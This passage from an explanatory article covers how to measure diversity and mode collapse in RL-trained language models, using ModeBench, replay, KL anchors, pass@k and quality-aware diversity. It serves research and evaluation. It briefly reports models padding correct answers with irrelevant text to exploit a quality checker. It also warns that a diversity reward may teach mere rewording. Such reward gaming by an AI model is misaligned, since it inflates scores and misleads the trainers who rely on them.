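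With the 0.5B model, the distance between responses was eight times as large for DQO as for GRPO, but almost all of that gap disappeared when only correct responses were compared. With the 1.5B model, much of the gap remained, although DQO still solved fewer problems than GRPO in eight attempts. Li and colleagues appear to have used a checker to score quality, and DQO's developers saw models in that setup add irrelevant text after a correct answer. This padding could explain some of the distance between correct responses. The distances between correct responses also cover different problems for each method, because they include only problems for which that method produced at least two correct responses.

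### What a group of eight can show

Coverage is a property of the model's whole distribution, and eight responses give little information about how many modes a model has. Eight responses include an average of 6.7 modes if the model has 20 equally likely modes, and 7.5 if it has 50. Under DARLING's rule, the average diversity scores would be 0.95 and 0.98, so losing 30 of 50 modes would lower the score by only 0.03.

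Rare modes have a more serious problem, which is that most groups don't contain them. A mode with a probability of 0.001 appears in about 0.8% of groups of eight responses and earns nothing in the others, however large the bonus for rarity is. Over eight such groups for the same prompt, the chance that the mode appears at all is about 6%. Raising that chance to 50% would take 693 responses, or 87 groups.

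Li and colleagues simulated training a model that chose among 300 possible responses, which included two correct modes with equal rewards. In 832 of 900 runs, one of the two modes fell below one expected response per group within 1,000 updates. In only 2.6% of those runs did the mode rise back above that level within the next 200 updates. The threshold is not extreme, since one expected response in a group of eight means a probability of 12.5%. The simulation did not include a diversity bonus, which could have helped a mode that still appeared occasionally. A real model can also regain a mode through training on other prompts.

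### ModeBench

Testing coverage requires a reliable way to identify modes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, introduces ModeBench, a benchmark with five kinds of task. The program that checks each answer also identifies its mode, without an embedding model or a judge.

| Domain | Task | Two answers share a mode if they have | Known modes per problem |
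|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Complete a colouring in which linked points differ | The same colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target from given numbers | The same calculation, apart from the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each given number | The same divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Choose steps that solve an equation | The same intermediate equations | 5.0 |
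| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients within nutritional limits | The same ingredients | 18.2 |

The last column gives the average for the easiest of the benchmark's five levels. The known modes are not always a complete list.

The main measure is pairwise correct-mode diversity, the chance that two correct responses use different modes:

PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct responses that belong to mode c. It is the mean pairwise distance of earlier sections with a distance of 0 inside a mode and 1 between modes. PCMD ignores wrong answers, but it is not coverage. An even split between two modes scores 0.5 whether two modes exist or 229.

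d'Aliberti and colleagues trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters for eight passes over 384 prompts per domain, with 16 responses per prompt. They then counted the modes in eight responses to new prompts. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the number of modes beyond the first fell by 98% to 99% in the smallest model and by 42% to 72% in the larger two. Before training, the 3B model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22. Accuracy often rose over the same period, so a trainer who watched only accuracy would have missed the loss.

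With the 0.5B model, raising the group size from 16 to 24 barely helped, increasing the average PCMD from 0.004 to 0.008. Training for 12 passes instead of eight raised it only to 0.013.

### What replay and a KL anchor preserve

The remedy in the same paper is replay. For each prompt, training stores the first correct response from each mode, up to 16 modes, and regularly raises the probability of all stored responses with equal weight. A mode that has appeared once therefore keeps receiving updates even if the model stops producing it, but replay cannot recover a mode that never appeared.

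Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised average PCMD by 0.294 in the 0.5B model and 0.134 in the 3B model, and raised pass@8 by 34 and 28 percentage points, respectively. Part of this gain did not come from balancing modes. A variant that stored only the first correct mode for each prompt reached an average PCMD of 0.218, compared with 0.372 for full replay and 0.004 without replay, so replaying one correct mode was apparently enough to prevent much of the collapse.

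A KL penalty instead keeps the model close to its starting point. The table compares the strongest penalty in the experiment (β = 0.3) with replay, both added to Dr. GRPO on the 0.5B model.

| Domain | Method | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL anchor | 82.5% | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 79.7% | 0.557 |
| MathIR | KL anchor | 20.7% | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 81.6% | 0.039 |

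On PantryPlan, the untrained model already chose varied ingredients, with a PCMD of 0.91, and the KL anchor preserved that variety. On MathIR, the anchor held the model back from learning the task. Replay preserved the model's ability to solve the equations, but the model nearly always solved them by one route. On the graph problems, no KL setting matched replay's balance of accuracy and diversity.

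d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested SetPO, which gives each response leave-one-out credit based on embeddings. Averaged over the five domains, it raised PCMD by 0.066 compared with Dr. GRPO, and its clearest gain was on PantryPlan. GAPO, which rewards rare modes using the checker's own labels, raised PCMD by 0.225. The best replay method raised it by 0.320. This was a hard test for embeddings, because a PantryPlan answer is just six binary digits and a text embedding probably reflects little about the ingredients they stand for. The team also didn't tune the rival methods for the benchmark.

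One experiment tested whether the extra modes were useful. After the model had answered, the experiment removed an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four correct responses still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance of finding a working response by 20 percentage points on Graph and by 8 to 10 points on Countdown, Python and PantryPlan. On MathIR, where replay had added almost no variety, the gain was 0.1 points.

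All these results depend on how the checker defines a mode. For example, a function that finds a factor of 18 could return 3 or 6, which belong to the same factor pair. Counting the two factors in each pair as one mode reduced replay's gain on Python problems at the second level from 0.43 extra modes per eight responses to 0.08.

### Counting only good outputs

For open-ended tasks without a complete list of modes, one can at least leave out bad outputs. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, define effective semantic diversity as

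number of different meanings among the valid outputs / number of all outputs

Suppose two models each write 32 programs. Eight of the first model's programs work, and all eight do different things. The second model writes 28 working programs, which do 12 different things between them. The first model has no duplicates among its working programs, but it scores only 8/32 = 0.25 on distinct working behaviors per sample. The second scores 12/32 = 0.375, so it is more useful to someone drawing 32 samples.

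Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming prompts. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned a value, and two programs had the same meaning if all their outputs matched. For 100 story prompts, a language model judged quality and similarity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much models trained with reinforcement learning differed from supervised fine-tuned ones.

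| Task | Diversity without regard to quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | −2.29 | +2.49 |
| Stories | −4.67 | +2.76 |

For programs, the first column is an embedding-based measure. Taking quality into account reversed the result on both tasks. The valid programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from supervised models, but preference-tuned models wrote so many more valid programs that they still scored higher when quality was counted.

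The size of this effect is less certain than the table suggests. The team replaced the simple count with a score based on pairs, and the printed formula for programs treats any pair with one valid and one invalid program as different. If 16 of 32 programs are valid and all 16 do the same thing, the score is 0.52, whereas it is 0 if all 32 are valid and do the same thing. The formula for stories avoids this error by multiplying the difference between two stories by both quality scores. But raising both scores from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the result by 2.56, so a model can increase its score without offering more ideas. Applying a fixed quality threshold and then counting is easier to interpret.

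Later studies agree that tuning narrows outputs when diversity is measured without considering quality. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories from base models and their instruction-tuned versions. A judge labelled attributes such as genre, location and imagery, and the labels varied much less after tuning. In most settings, larger tuned models varied less than smaller ones. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports the semantic diversity of news summaries from Llama-3.1-8B as 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.35 after GRPO and 0.21 after PPO. When the models also had supervised training on the news data, all the methods scored 0.30 or 0.31, so the loss of diversity isn't inevitable.

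*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) shows a trade-off between diversity and quality in Llama-3-8B. The base model produced 3.15 times as many distinct clusters as the aligned model, but the aligned model's average reward was 5.95 times as high, though ratios of reward-model scores mean little.

Studies that separate valid from invalid answers fit Shypula and colleagues' finding better. Karouzos and colleagues still found some narrowing among correct responses from Olmo 3, which matches the extra repetition that Shypula and colleagues found among valid programs. In ModeBench, training could raise the total number of correct modes in eight responses while reducing the number of additional correct modes beyond the first, because the model solved more problems at least once.

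That compensation stops when a model is nearly always right. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven commercial and open models released in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On third-level problems in four domains, the models answered at least 99% of prompts correctly within eight attempts, yet the eight responses contained only 1.35 to 1.79 correct modes on average. In the Graph domain, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were correct, but 95% of response pairs gave the same colouring.

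More sampling didn't reveal many of the missing modes. With 512 responses per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.7 colourings on third-level Graph problems and 1.3 of the roughly 355 modes on Python problems. The prompts ask for one answer, so these figures describe the models' default behaviour, not what they could do if asked for variety.

### What pass@k shows and misses

Many papers use pass@k as evidence of diversity. If a model has probability P of solving a problem in one attempt, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives its expected score on that problem as

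pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

and averages this over problems. In practice, P is unknown. As *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) explains, one can sample n responses, count the c correct ones and use

1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

For example, with two correct responses out of eight, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Neither formula includes the number of methods. If a model's only method improves from a 10% to a 20% success rate, pass@8 rises from 57% to 83% without a new method. A model that solves a problem by algebra in half its attempts has a pass@8 of 99.6%, and this stays the same if the model learns to solve it by algebra in a quarter of its attempts and by geometry in another quarter. *LUMOS* (2026) also notes that pass@k does not account for the diversity of correct solutions.

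*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) draws the opposite inference, taking consistent gains from k = 1 to k = 16 as a sign that the model has found a broader set of strategies. That is one possible cause, but a single method that became more reliable would produce the same pattern.

In the replay experiments, pass@32 on AMC23, a set of competition problems, was 87.5% for the starting model, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% with replay. The checker evaluated only the final answer, so replay stored one correct response per problem. Replay recovered most of the loss even though it could not balance different methods.

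Another difficulty is that random guesses are more likely to succeed when k is large. On a question with four options, random guessing reaches a pass@8 of 90%, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises the same concern about mathematics problems with few plausible numerical answers. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would have a 12% chance of success in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32.

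A fall in pass@k at large k is still informative, because it shows that the model now almost never solves some problems it used to solve occasionally. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found such a loss even on the training questions. With the same total number of samples, models in reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer questions than the untrained model. The narrowing also spread from solved questions to unsolved ones, for which the models gave fewer different final answers even though those questions produced no reward signal of their own.

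Song and colleagues also distinguish variety during training from variety in the finished model. A bonus for answers that have been rare so far can help a model find solutions, but the final model may still repeat one of them. Counting all the modes that appeared during training would therefore overstate the final model's coverage.

### A test for a real training run

A trainer can check a diversity reward with a separate evaluation after training. The following procedure draws mainly on ModeBench.

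1. Choose held-out prompts. Include tasks for which a program can identify modes, as well as prompts like those users will send. Compare the trained model with its starting model and with one trained on the same data using the quality score alone.

2. Define the modes before looking at the results. For open-ended prompts, people can list the kinds of good answer and a judge can assign responses to them, with human checks on a sample. The judge should not use the training embedder or a classifier trained on the same labels as the reward. EmbDivBench showed that even good embedding measures mix several components of diversity. It is also worth repeating the count with a coarser definition, since a gain that then disappears may consist of trivial differences.

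3. Set a quality threshold and apply it to every model. A response that fails still counts as one of the samples, because the user had to wait for it. The threshold should cover the whole response, including any text after the answer.

4. Draw enough samples. A mode with a probability of 5% has a 96% chance of appearing in 64 responses, but a mode with a probability of 1% has only a 47% chance. Detecting the rarer mode with 95% confidence takes about 300 responses.

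5. Count modes in two ways. Suppose that N responses include c valid ones, and n_j of them belong to mode j. The expected number of valid modes in k responses is

Σⱼ [1 − (N−n_j choose k) / (N choose k)]

The expected number in m valid responses has the same form, with c in place of N and m in place of k.

The two counts can disagree. In the example below, each model wrote 64 responses.

| Model | Valid responses in each mode | Modes in 8 responses | Modes in 4 valid responses |
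|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30, 8, 2 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Second | 10, 6, 4 | 1.75 | 2.37 |

The first model produces slightly more valid modes per eight responses because twice as many of its responses are valid. The second model's valid responses are spread more evenly across modes. A trainer who reports only the number of valid modes could mistake better accuracy for greater variety.

6. Compare the same prompts across models. The second count exists only for prompts with enough valid responses, and a more accurate model will have more of these, often harder ones. Using only the prompts that qualify for every model removes this difference. Several training seeds are also necessary, because chance can determine which mode survives a run.

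7. Check that the extra modes are useful. For a planning task, one can remove an option and see whether any of the sampled plans still works. For suggestions, users can say which of the additional answers they would consider. If the embedding score has risen but neither the mode counts nor this test has improved, the reward has probably taught the model to vary its wording.
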